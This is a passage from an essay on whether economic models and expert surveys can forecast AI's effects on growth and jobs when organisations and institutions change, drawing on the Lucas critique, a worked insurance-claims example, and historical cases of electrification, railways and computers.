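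Other respondents said they expected institutions to change. Some of the 20% who forecast the fastest growth expected breakthroughs in governance as well as science. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some doubted whether US GDP would still be a relevant measure, asking whether it would include production in outer space. It also reports that others thought the United States might no longer exist, a belief they could not sensibly express as an annual change in GDP.

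The policy questions left even less room for such views. Respondents judged, one at a time, six measures that included retraining, a universal basic income and a job guarantee, and were told to ignore the political conditions needed to pass them. That is a reasonable way to estimate a policy's effect, but it leaves out whether AI would make governments more likely to adopt the policy. Some respondents raised this themselves, writing that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable. Others wrote that retraining schemes designed for a normal economy might not keep up with automation.

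### Do the numbers fit the scenario?

Cunningham thinks experts don't really assume very capable AI when told to. His later draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He regards the rapid scenario as close to AGI and notes that it describes 2030, which leaves another twenty years of progress before 2050, the year of the forecasts.

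To show what growth to expect, he treats AGI as extra workers in a standard equation for output,

$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$$

with capital $K$, labour $L$ and technology $A$ as before. He supposes that the world starts with chips equivalent to 100 million workers and that the number doubles every year. Once machines make up most of the workforce, $L$ nearly doubles each year too. Output then rises by a factor of $2^{2/3}$, or 59 percent a year, even if capital and technology stay the same. (Cunningham's draft gives a third, which is too low for this equation.) Part of the extra output goes into more capital, so growth accelerates until land, energy or minerals run short. Compared with that, 3.5 percent a year looks like a forecast for some other scenario.

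The best argument for the economists' forecasts is that AI would do most tasks but not all of them. In the model from the previous section, tasks that only people can do limit growth across the whole economy. This effect is large, but probably not large enough to justify the forecasts. Suppose that by 2050 AI did 80 percent of the work that people were paid for in 2024, at a tenth of the cost. With the same elasticity of 0.5, productivity would be about 2.2 times as high. Spread evenly over 25 years, that is an extra 3 percent a year, before counting any additional investment, whereas economists expect about one extra percentage point a year.

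Slow adoption could explain the difference, and the economists do expect adoption to be slow. If AI progresses rapidly, they forecast that generative AI will assist with only 24 percent of work hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. These figures exclude work that no longer involves a person, but they still suggest that many employers would go decades without using AI that outperforms their staff. Cunningham replies that when potential output doubles every year, growth would be very fast even with a long lag in adoption. He similarly argues that regulation would have to become far tighter to hold growth down, while the rewards for evading it, or for seceding from the country that imposed it, would grow enormously. His argument therefore includes a forecast about institutions, that existing rules would give way, and he offers much less support for this forecast than for his arithmetic.

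Some people have told Cunningham that the moderate medians reflect a belief that AGI could either raise or lower GDP. He answers that such a belief should show up in the pessimistic forecasts, which are the rates respondents thought growth had only a one in ten chance of falling below. For the late 2020s, the economists' median pessimistic forecast was 1.2 percent with rapid AI progress and 1.0 percent without that assumption. If they seriously expected AI to cause collapse or mass unrest, the forecast with rapid progress should be the lower of the two. Their optimistic forecasts rose much more, from 4.0 to 5.5 percent, so they are less certain about growth under rapid progress, but mainly about how high it would be.

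Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that respondents kept their forecasts too close to the historical data the survey displayed prominently. This is plausible, and future surveys could test it by hiding the charts from half the respondents.

Cunningham names several people who seem to expect AGI without such upheaval, including the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Imas, and wonders whether they mean something weaker by the term. He also quotes the economist John Horton, who questions whether economists have much insight into very large changes. Horton recalls that many of the best post-war economists judged the Soviet Union's future less accurately than ordinary members of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist campaign group. If Horton is right, the survey is weak evidence of what would happen, though still good evidence of what economists believe. The same doubt applies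 to Cunningham's equation, which is one of economists' standard tools.

### How well have forecasters done so far?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions about AI against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly.

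Other assessments are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on five tests of AI ability. The forecasters were almost exactly right on two, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on the last. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reviews the group's own scenario of very fast progress. On one measure of coding ability, AI had advanced at about two thirds of the pace shown in the group's original graph, which an error had made too steep. Forecasters in a separate survey were less accurate about revenue than about technology, and AI companies earned about twice what they predicted.

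This record is mostly relevant to the probabilities that Karger and colleagues collected. Superforecasters gave rapid progress the lowest chance of any group, 12.6 percent, and Todd's results are a reason to think that is too low. But a higher chance would hardly change the economic forecasts. If the economists raised their probability of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent and kept their other views, their expected growth rate for the late 2020s would rise by less than half a percentage point. A separate panel that answered in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher chance, and its economic forecasts were much the same.

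Whether rapid AI would add one percentage point to growth or ten matters far more, and no one can score that forecast until such AI exists. We can also learn little from eighteen months of test results and company revenues about whether, by 2050, firms will still employ most workers or legislatures will have changed who owns the machines.

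## Why can a model fitted to today's economy mislead about a transformed one?

Both the growth models and the survey answers rely on patterns from past economies, such as how much firms invest when equipment gets cheaper or how slowly they adopt a new technology. In the 1970s economists used similar patterns to advise governments. Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) why that advice could be badly wrong even when the patterns fitted the past well.

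### The Lucas critique

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy machinery. Two economists had estimated from past data how investment responds to the cost of equipment, then calculated the effect of a credit as though companies expected it to be permanent. But governments often offer such credits only briefly, to lift a weak economy, and a company that expects the credit to end soon will hurry to buy machines it would otherwise have bought later. Lucas considered a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. Switching it on would raise the stock of machines companies want by about 4.5 times as much as the two economists' method predicted, or probably somewhat less after allowing for delivery delays.

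A typical forecasting model of the time had the form

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,\ x_t,\ \theta,\ \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is policy, $\varepsilon$ is chance, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the fraction of extra income that households spend. To compare policies, economists changed $x$ and held $\theta$ fixed. But $\theta$ reflects people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. Lucas therefore made $\theta$ a function of the rule the government uses to set policy. If the rule changes, so does $\theta$, and the old estimates no longer apply. In his words, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

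Lucas thought forecasting was still possible. Forecasters keep re-estimating their equations, so they can usually forecast a few quarters ahead. They can also predict the effect of a new policy if the government follows a clear rule that everyone understands, because they can then work out how people will respond.

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, measured the problem in simulated economies. Neural networks trained on an economy's ordinary behaviour predicted it closely, but after very rare shocks their errors grew to up to 40 times their usual size. Xu then trained the same networks on data that included rare conditions and other policies. This made their errors 10 to 280 times smaller where a new policy moved the economy into unfamiliar conditions. There are no real data on untried policies, so Xu generated the training data from a theoretical model in which people's preferences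 and the technology of production stay the same when policy changes.

### From a new policy to a new kind of firm

AI changes the technology of production itself, and perhaps also who organises it. Lucas's argument extends to this case as follows:

1. The numbers in a task-based model, such as cost shares and hours per task, reflect how people have divided work among jobs, departments and companies.
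2. They divided it that way partly because of what it cost to do each piece of work, check it and hand it on.
3. AI lowers some of those costs far more than others.
4. Managers, founders and legislators will therefore eventually divide the work differently, and the numbers will change.

This goes beyond Lucas, who set technological change aside in a footnote because he thought its effects on production probably resemble a random walk, drifting in no predictable direction. The extended argument is that technology changes the numbers systematically. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (Castañeda and Guerrero, 2019) likewise lists technological breakthroughs and institutional change as causes of unstable estimates, separate from people's responses to policy.

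The extended problem is also harder to repair. An economist who knows what companies want and how they produce can recalculate their response to a new tax credit. That won't work if networks of AI agents have replaced the companies, because nobody has observed how such networks decide what to buy. Wossnig (2026) considers such a "moving structure" the deepest limitation of his model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. The extension is also less precise. Lucas could calculate his 4.5 from an interest rate, a depreciation rate and the odds of a credit, but the four steps above give no estimate of how wrong a forecast about AI will be.

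### The claims office

Suppose an insurance office spends 10 hours on each claim, 5 drafting documents and 5 getting approvals. AI then takes over the drafting and does it in almost no time.

| | Drafting | Approvals | Total | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours | 1 |
| New approvals, no AI | 5 hours | 1 hour | 6 hours | 1.7 |
| AI, old approvals | 0 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours | 2 |
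| AI and new approvals | 0 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 10 |

If a file takes five hours to draft and another five to approve, an AI that drafts instantly can at most double output per hour. A task-based model would treat the approvals as work that only people can do and that limits everything else. But the file may need an hour from each of five managers only because their departments once kept separate paper records. If one manager with access to all the records can decide in an hour, output rises tenfold. A forecaster who studied only the AI would miss the gain beyond doubling, because it depends on how the organisation handles approvals.

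Together, the two changes also raise output per hour tenfold, more than the 3.3-fold gain from multiplying their separate effects of about 1.7 and 2. Redesigning approvals would save 40 percent of the office's time before AI, but 80 percent of the remaining time after it. AI therefore gives managers a stronger reason to redesign, so it becomes less plausible to assume they won't as AI improves. Redesign also affects jobs. Because the number of claims depends mostly on accidents, the office would need half its present hours with AI alone and a tenth with both changes.

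Companies found gains of this kind with much simpler computers. *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) describes how Ford planned to use new computer systems to cut its accounts payable staff of more than 500 by about 20 percent. The clerks spent most of their time on cases where the order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice did not match. Ford instead abolished the invoice and paid on delivery if the goods matched an order in a shared database. Where it introduced this process, it needed 75 percent fewer staff. At the insurer Mutual Benefit Life, an application had gone through as many as 30 steps and 19 people, and usually took 5 to 25 days. The company gave each application to one case manager, and the usual time fell to 2 to 5 days. Another insurer estimated that its staff worked for 17 minutes on an application that took 22 days to process.

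Hammer ran a consultancy in this field and chose successful cases, so we can't infer from them how often a redesign works. Some approvals catch fraud or satisfy a regulator, and these would still be needed after any redesign.

### When reorganising adds bottlenecks

Reorganising can also create work. Suppose the office adopts the one-hour approval, but its customers get AI too. Insurance Business' *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (2026) quotes industry executives who warn that AI-generated fake claims are outpacing insurers' defences. If staff must spend three hours on each claim checking that photographs and receipts are genuine, output per hour is 2.5 times today's level instead of 10 times. With nine hours of checks, output per hour would be the same as today.

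Delays can grow much faster than the workload. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which AI speeds up first drafts, but some errors survive human review and create more work later. If staff are already near capacity, faster drafting can slow the whole workflow. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, an item's average time in the system is one divided by the gap between capacity and arrivals. If reviewers can handle 10 claims a day, an increase in arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a day raises a claim's average time in the system from half a day to two days.

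*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a software company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. Changes written by AI also took about 20 percent longer to review, which the company's usual count of completed changes did not show. The company then routed reviews to automated tools, which within months covered more changes than human reviewers did. A forecast based only on the speed of writing code would have been too high at first, while one that treated human review as a permanent limit would soon have been too low.

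A company that automates review still needs to coordinate. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that when AI agents finish each piece of work sooner, people who depend on each other's work may have to adjust to each other more often. A company with very fast agents could therefore spend more of its time on coordination than it does now.

### What GDP and employment would measure

Even a correct forecast can mislead if the quantity it predicts no longer means what it used to. GDP adds up the value of finished goods and services, mostly at market prices. If a household's own AI prepares a tax return that an accountant used to prepare for $300, GDP falls by up to $300, though the return may be just as good. Courts don't sell their judgments, so statisticians in many countries value them largely by their production cost. If AI halved that cost, the measured value of the courts' work could fall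 even if they decided as many cases as before.

Large changes in relative prices also make growth harder to measure, because the result depends on which period's prices are used. Suppose an economy produces 100 pages of translation and 100 haircuts, at a dollar each. Later it produces 1,000 pages at ten cents each, and still 100 haircuts at a dollar. At the old prices, output has grown by a factor of 5.5, from $200 to $1,100. At the new prices, it has grown by a factor of 1.8, from $110 to $200. American statisticians use the geometric mean of two such figures, which here is 3.2.

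Employment statistics depend even more on today's economic arrangements. The official US survey counts people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week. A woman who spends an hour a week supervising the AI agents that earn her living would count as employed, just like a nurse who works forty hours. A man who lives comfortably on dividends from machines would be outside the labour force, along with people who have given up looking for work. A 12 percent unemployment rate means widespread hardship where people live on wages, but it might not where most income comes from owning machines.

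Early changes may be hard to see in the statistics. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) warns that headcounts can hide reorganised teams and delegated tasks, and that an apparent productivity gain may be work that has moved to someone else. Lee (2026), in *Position*, adds that official labour statistics appear late, contain little about tasks and often come from surveys that fewer people answer each year.

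### Does Popper's argument rule out forecasting institutions?

If new institutions matter so much, forecasters might try to predict them. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps, which amount to this:

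1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can do what theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore the search for laws of historical development, which Popper called historicism, is misguided.

Popper argued that we cannot predict future discoveries, because if we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* describes a more formal proof he published later, which holds that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know how farming would improve.

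The argument is convincing about details, because predicting the exact contract law that AI agents will use in 2060 would mean drafting that law today. But many useful forecasts need much less detail. For example, Hammond's prediction that cheap AI lawyers would force the courts to change doesn't depend on which solution people invent. Popper himself allowed for predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions.

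His second step is also less convincing about the pace of discovery than about its content. Lee points out that AI researchers have found predictable relationships between a model's error and its size, training data and computing power. Forecasters can use these relationships without knowing how the next system will work, although a lower error doesn't directly show which jobs the system will be able to do.

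Popper's argument rules out detailed predictions of future institutions, but it allows conditional forecasts of the problems those institutions will have to solve. It equally rules out a flat prediction that today's institutions will survive, since nobody can know that people won't invent better ones. Malthus went wrong by holding farming methods fixed. Forecasts can also change what they predict. McDonough notes that capitalists could read Marx, learn what weaknesses he saw in capitalism and take steps to prevent a revolution. Legislators can likewise read a forecast of mass unemployment and act to prevent it.

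### The defence of fixed institutions

Economists can reply that a model with fixed institutions is a legitimate way to work out what would happen if those institutions stayed the same. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, distinguishes counterfactuals from forecasts and argues that even the method Lucas recommended for comparing policies is open to Lucas's own critique. A finance minister who asks what will happen to tax revenue if the law stays the same wants a counterfactual, and a model with fixed laws is the right tool. Its answer may persuade the minister to change the law. But where legislatures would probably act, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the answer is a warning rather than an estimate of what will happen.

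Forecasters can also defend the assumption of fixed institutions over short horizons. Lucas agreed that his critique seldom matters for short-term forecasts, but he gave the exception of a temporary income tax, which leads people to immediately start spending a larger share of their after-tax income. Organisations can also change quickly, as the software company did when it reorganised its reviews within months. The assumption is safe over a short horizon only if the people who could change the arrangement will not do so in that time.

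A third reply, which is harder to answer and close to Epoch AI's defence of its planner, is that a model can fit any story if the forecaster can set its institutions freely. In the claims office with AI drafting, output per hour is 10 divided by the hours that approvals take. A forecaster can get a hundredfold gain by assuming that approvals take six minutes, or almost no gain by assuming nine hours. The result then only reflects the forecaster's guess about approvals. Xu found that the most flexible networks, which could fit ordinary conditions very well, were among the worst in unfamiliar ones.

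Castañeda and Guerrero suggest limiting this freedom by replacing a fixed number with a stable rule for how the number changes. In their model, officials judge how much they can steal by looking at how much others steal, because an unusually greedy official is easier to catch, and the government moves money away from programmes with scandals. The level of corruption follows from these rules instead of being assumed. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) applies a similar idea to firms by making their size depend on what people and AI agents can do. For the claims office, the rule might be that managers drop a check once it costs more than the mistakes it catches. Researchers could test that rule in existing offices, but the method still needs a fixed assumption, which is that managers go on following the rule after AI has changed the office.

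### A test for fixing institutions

A forecaster can reasonably hold an institution fixed if no version of it that could plausibly exist by the forecast date would change the answer enough to affect the decision that depends on it. To check this:

1. Find the numbers in the model that depend on the institution, and calculate the result with them fixed.
2. Ask who would gain or lose from that result, whether they could change the institution or go around it, and how long that would take.
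3. Recalculate with the most different versions that they could have in place by the forecast date.
4. Check that the predicted quantity still means the same thing in those versions. If not, choose another quantity.
5. If the answer barely changes, keep the institution fixed. If it changes a lot, give the range, or state clearly that the forecast holds only under present rules.

Suppose staff contracts and rules about who may authorise payments keep approvals in the claims office between four and five hours for the next year. Output per hour with AI drafting will then be 2 to 2.5 times today's level, and a forecast that fixes approvals at five hours is good enough for deciding whether to buy the software. Over ten years, approvals might fall to one hour, or rise to eight if fraud gets worse, so output per hour could be anywhere from 1.25 to 10 times today's level. A college deciding how many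 claims handlers to train for the 2030s shouldn't rely on a forecast that fixes approvals at five hours. The same assumption would barely affect a forecast of national GDP for that decade, because claims offices are a tiny part of the economy.

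## What happened to organisations in earlier technological revolutions, and did forecasters foresee it?

Electric power led firms to rebuild their factories with new layouts, but the firms were still companies with hired workers. A forecaster in 1900 therefore had to allow for new layouts, but could safely have assumed that the company and the wage contract would stay the same. Railways and computers also changed some arrangements far more than others, and the changes usually took decades to spread.

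### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory of the 1880s, a single engine usually drove all the machines. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains that the machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

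Manufacturers moved away from this system in steps:

1. From 1883, some owners put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. In the 1890s, owners began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which engineers called group drive. Machines that did related work could now stand together, and one department could shut down while the others ran.
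3. Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space that the belts had filled.

Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the most common method only in the late 1910s and 1920s. Output per hour of work rose 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, and 72 percent over the next decade.

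Acemoglu's method of multiplying a cost share by a cost saving would have given a tiny estimate of the electric motor's benefit. Energy made up between 0.5 and 3 percent of a manufacturer's costs, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, so the saving was at most 0.75 percent of costs. Even a motor that drove the machines for free would have saved less than a tenth of costs. Yet in 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and satisfied customers were probably the most likely to send in reports, so his figure is more of an upper limit than an average.

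*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) gives a more careful estimate, based on the records of 714 North Carolina cotton mills. Between 1905 and 1926, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Damron compared each mill with itself before and after electrification, which removes any lasting advantage of better-run mills. Mills that electrified raised their total factor productivity by 9 percent relative to those that did not, at least twelve times the gain given by the cost-share calculation.

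Extra machinery and power explain little of this gain. The mills did not run more night shifts or, as far as the records show, make better cloth. Damron concludes that the gain must have come from rearranging the machines, and finds that fully electric mills were more productive than mills that kept some steam or water power. The evidence for rearrangement is indirect, because the state's reports did not record where the machines stood. Some of the gain might also have come from other changes made in the same year, such as hiring a better manager. The best-paid men in electrified mills earned about 4.5 percent more and the best-paid women about 3.5 percent more, but the lowest wages did not change. Damron attributes this to better layouts, which needed fewer people to carry materials around.

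Owners had good reasons to wait. Most had a steam plant that still worked. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and many factories were too far from a cheap supply of power. In North Carolina, being near a hydropower plant made a factory more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres.

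Changes in law also affected the timing. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, point out that electricity companies largely escaped regulation by town governments, which helped them attract capital and build regional networks. War and then new immigration laws ended mass migration from Europe. After 1920, industrial workers' real hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think that these labour market changes and the electric factory together produced the surge of the 1920s, when manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5 percent a year after three decades of less than 1 percent. On their account, predicting the surge would have required forecasting the immigration laws as well as the electric motor.

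### Railways, managers and the federal government

Railways created a need for middle managers, who supervise other managers and themselves report to salaried executives. The historian Alfred Chandler argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that the United States had none as late as 1840. Owners and partners ran most firms in person. Nobody could run a railway with hundreds of miles of single track that way, because trains would collide unless somebody coordinated them.

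In October 1841, two passenger trains collided head-on on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts. The company responded by splitting the line into divisions and giving each division officers with set duties and a clear chain of command. Larger railways extended this system in the 1850s and used the telegraph to track their trains. By 1891 the Pennsylvania Railroad employed more than 110,000 people, nearly three times as many as the US armed forces. Manufacturers built similar hierarchies mainly from the 1880s, once railways and the telegraph let them sell to the whole country. Critics of Chandler's account give more weight to corporate law and to companies' wish to escape price competition, especially in the merger wave around 1900.

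Adam Smith had given a theoretical reason to doubt that large companies would spread. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he argued that directors would be careless with other people's money, so companies with many shareholders and no monopoly could succeed only in routine businesses such as banking, insurance and canals. His argument was sensible when owners had no way to check on a distant manager, but he didn't foresee that faster communication and better accounts would make such checks much easier.

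The US government had the same difficulty with distant staff. Mastrorocco and Teso (2026), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, digitised its staff registers for 1817 to 1905. Leaving out the Post Office and a few other services, they counted 917 federal employees in 1817, 5,856 in 1859 and 79,835 in 1905. If staff had grown only as fast as the population after 1859, there would have been about 16,000 in 1905.

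Early in the nineteenth century, officials in Washington could barely supervise a customs collector in a distant port. In 1851 the Treasury appointed eight appraisers to inspect customs offices. An appraiser in the median district needed about 148 hours of non-stop travel on the railways of the time to visit every office and report back. The 1890 network would have roughly halved that time. Department heads couldn't inspect their staff properly, so they hired people they trusted, often through friends, relatives or their political party. That kept the government small, because trusted people were scarce. It also meant that a new president's appointees replaced much of the staff.

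Companies built railways to places that were growing anyway, so it is hard to show that railways caused the government to grow. Mastrorocco and Teso therefore compared counties with similar railway construction nearby and similar changes in market access, but different changes in travel time to Washington. A new line several states away could shorten a county's travel time to the capital. Faster travel to Washington made a county more likely to have federal staff, while faster travel to other large cities had no effect.

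A 2026 study estimates that, without the century's reductions in travel time, the share of counties with any federal employee would have been 14.5 percentage points lower by 1900. The share would still have reached around 45 percent, up from 15 percent before the Civil War, so most of the expansion had other causes. The telegraph may have been one of them. Kellogg Insight's *How the Railroad Laid the Tracks for Modern Government* mentions it alongside the railway, but the 2026 estimates use only travel times.

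Other results suggest that supervision was at least part of the reason. The effect came mainly from tax offices, where staff had the most opportunity to steal. Where travel times fell, employees kept their jobs longer and fewer shared a surname with a colleague. When the administration changed in 1861, 72 percent of federal staff left, compared with 35 percent in 1897. Congress first required hiring on merit in 1883, about half a century after the first railways, and initially for only a small share of posts. Mastrorocco and Teso acknowledge that faster communication may also have helped Washington solve problems for its local offices.

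Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, expects AI to make supervision much cheaper again. He leaves open whether bureaucracies will grow because regulators can enforce more detailed rules, or shrink because software does the enforcing. The railway case can't settle this, because trains helped inspectors reach local staff but couldn't do the staff's work.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

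In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that electric motors had once been in the same position. He updated the argument in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), quoting figures that showed computers provided 0.56 percent of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8 percent in 1990. By that measure, computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electrification had through factories at the start of the twentieth century.

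David also writes that companies used personal computers to produce better-looking documents and charts, but changed little about how people worked together. Many of the computers were so poorly integrated that they served as terminals for the company's old mainframe. This resembles the first step of electrification, when owners attached a motor to the existing shaft. Ford's accounts payable department was closer to unit drive, because it abolished the invoice instead of processing it faster.

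In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt looked for this pattern in data on individual American firms. They found that computers, reorganised work and new products were complements, meaning that each was worth more to a firm that had the others. The reorganised workplaces had broader jobs for ordinary staff, more self-managing teams and more decisions made lower down in the hierarchy. But firms chose whether to reorganise, and good managers may have been quicker both to buy computers and to change how people worked. The results are therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would be.

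Reorganisation can also lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company has 100 staff who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing goods and redesign the company's work around a new technology. Annual output falls from $10 million to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10 percent, because statisticians don't count the new design as output. Once the new design is in use, the same 100 people produce $12 million a year. Measured productivity rises by a third, but part of that rise is the return on two years of uncounted investment.

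Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 percent above the official level if hidden investments of this kind had been counted. The J-curve is less useful to someone forecasting during the dip, because a company that is building something valuable and a company that is wasting its money on computers can both report falling productivity. David himself warned that firms might put resources into "blind alleys" and later abandon them.

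He nevertheless expected a strong recovery, and one came. Growth in American output per hour roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, to about 3 percent a year, but slowed again after about 2004. The comparison with electricity had correctly suggested a delay followed by a surge, but it was a poor guide to how long the surge would last. The fast growth that began in the 1920s continued, by David and Wright's dating, until the 1970s.

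### How far the three cases can be trusted

These are three of the most successful technologies in history, and historians study them because they changed so much. A fair sample would include technologies that companies adopted without reorganising. Steam power is a partial example. Devine notes that replacing water wheels with steam engines changed factory design far less than electricity did, yet Damron finds that steam and electricity brought comparable productivity gains. But economic historians attribute most of steam's benefit to larger factories with more division of labour, so organisation may have mattered there too.

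The delays also depend on when one starts counting. Electric factories became normal about 40 years after an electric motor was first used in manufacturing. The productivity surge that followed computers began in 1995, which was 44 years after the first commercial American computer but 24 years after the first microprocessor. Anyone who uses these cases to predict the delay for AI must first decide whether to count from neural networks, chatbots or agents.

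Individual organisations often moved much faster than the averages suggest. The Western Railroad reorganised soon after its collision. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with workshops in six wings, a layout that would have been very awkward to power from one central shaft. Most other companies took decades to follow. Historical delays are therefore a reasonable guide to when national output will respond, but a poor one to when the first reorganised companies will appear.

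### Five forecasts and what happened

Some people at the time tried to predict how technology would change organisations. We can compare their forecasts with the assumption that existing arrangements would continue, but only if we score their predictions about the technology separately, because a forecaster who was wrong about the technology may have been right about organisations by luck.

The engineers who debated electric drive around 1900 largely foresaw the outcome but misjudged the timing. In the 1890s most of them advised against giving small machines their own motors, a method known as unit drive. By 1904, Devine reports, most observers expected unit drive to replace other methods for nearly all large tools, and the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that it would "soon be adopted for even very small machines". It prevailed some fifteen years or more later, and in 1926 an engineer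 at General Electric still thought it hard to say which method was better without knowing the details of the factory. David calls this mistake, in which people see the distant future clearly but miss the obstacles just ahead, "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age.

John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930) that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He was right, as American output per person is now near the top of that range. He also thought people would want so little more that they might share the remaining work in a 15-hour week. American factory workers averaged about 42 hours a week in 1930, and private-sector employees now average about 34. A forecast of no change would have been off by about 8 hours, while Keynes's is off by about 19. The working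 week would have to fall by more than half in the few years left for the 15-hour week to arrive on time. People did take some of their extra leisure through longer education and retirement, and many more women took paid jobs.

In *Management in the 1980's*, a 1958 article that helped to popularise the term "information technology", the American management scholars Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that computers and mathematical methods would take over much of middle managers' routine planning. They expected top executives to regain control of decisions they had delegated, and many middle managers to lose status and pay. Computers did spread through management, but the share of American workers who were executives or managers rose from about 11 percent in 1983 to more than 14 percent in 2000. Inflated job titles may explain part of that increase, and large companies did remove layers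 of management from the late 1980s. Bresnahan and colleagues found that heavy use of computers went with more decisions being made at lower levels, contrary to the forecast that top executives would regain control.

In *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* (1960), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that well before 1985 machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. Machines were still far from able to do so in 1985. But in 1960 Simon also expected companies to remain hierarchies and people to remain employed, doing whatever they were still relatively better at than machines, and both were true in 1985. He was less accurate about clerical departments, which he thought would be more automated than most factories by then. Clerical workers were a larger share of the workforce in 1980 than in 1960.

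The last forecast appeared in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1987), by Thomas Malone, JoAnne Yates and Robert Benjamin. They argued that computer networks would make it much cheaper to find and deal with suppliers, so companies would buy more of what they had been making themselves. They were right about the networks, several years before most people had heard of the internet. In 1994 Brynjolfsson, Malone and two colleagues tested in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* whether firms would shrink as a result. They found that average firm size in American industries fell after investment in information technology, most strongly after one to two years.

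That result supported the forecast, though one of the forecasters had helped to test it. The evidence is also indirect, because a firm can shrink its workforce by automating a task as well as by paying a supplier to do it. The share of American private-sector workers employed by firms with at least 500 employees later rose, from about 45 percent in the late 1980s to more than half by the mid-2010s, which seems to fit the forecast less well. But companies did contract out a great deal of cleaning, payroll and manufacturing, and online marketplaces grew enormously. Someone relying on the forecast, or assuming no change, would not have expected large firms and outside contracting both to expand.

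| Forecast | Technology | Organisation | Better than assuming no change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, 1904: a motor on each machine | Right | Right, but years too early | Not for 1910, but yes for 1930 |
| Keynes, 1930: a 15-hour week by 2030 | Right | Wrong | No |
| Leavitt and Whisler, 1958: fewer powers for middle managers by the 1980s | Broadly right | Mostly wrong | No |
| Simon, 1960: automated hierarchies by 1985 | Far too early | Mostly right | About the same |
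| Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1987: more buying from markets | Right | Mixed | Unclear |

### Did theory beat the assumption of no change?

In these five cases, forecasters mostly did not foresee what happened to organisations. They were right or broadly right about the technology in four cases, but their forecasts about organisations were clearly more accurate than assuming no change in only one, and then only over a long horizon.

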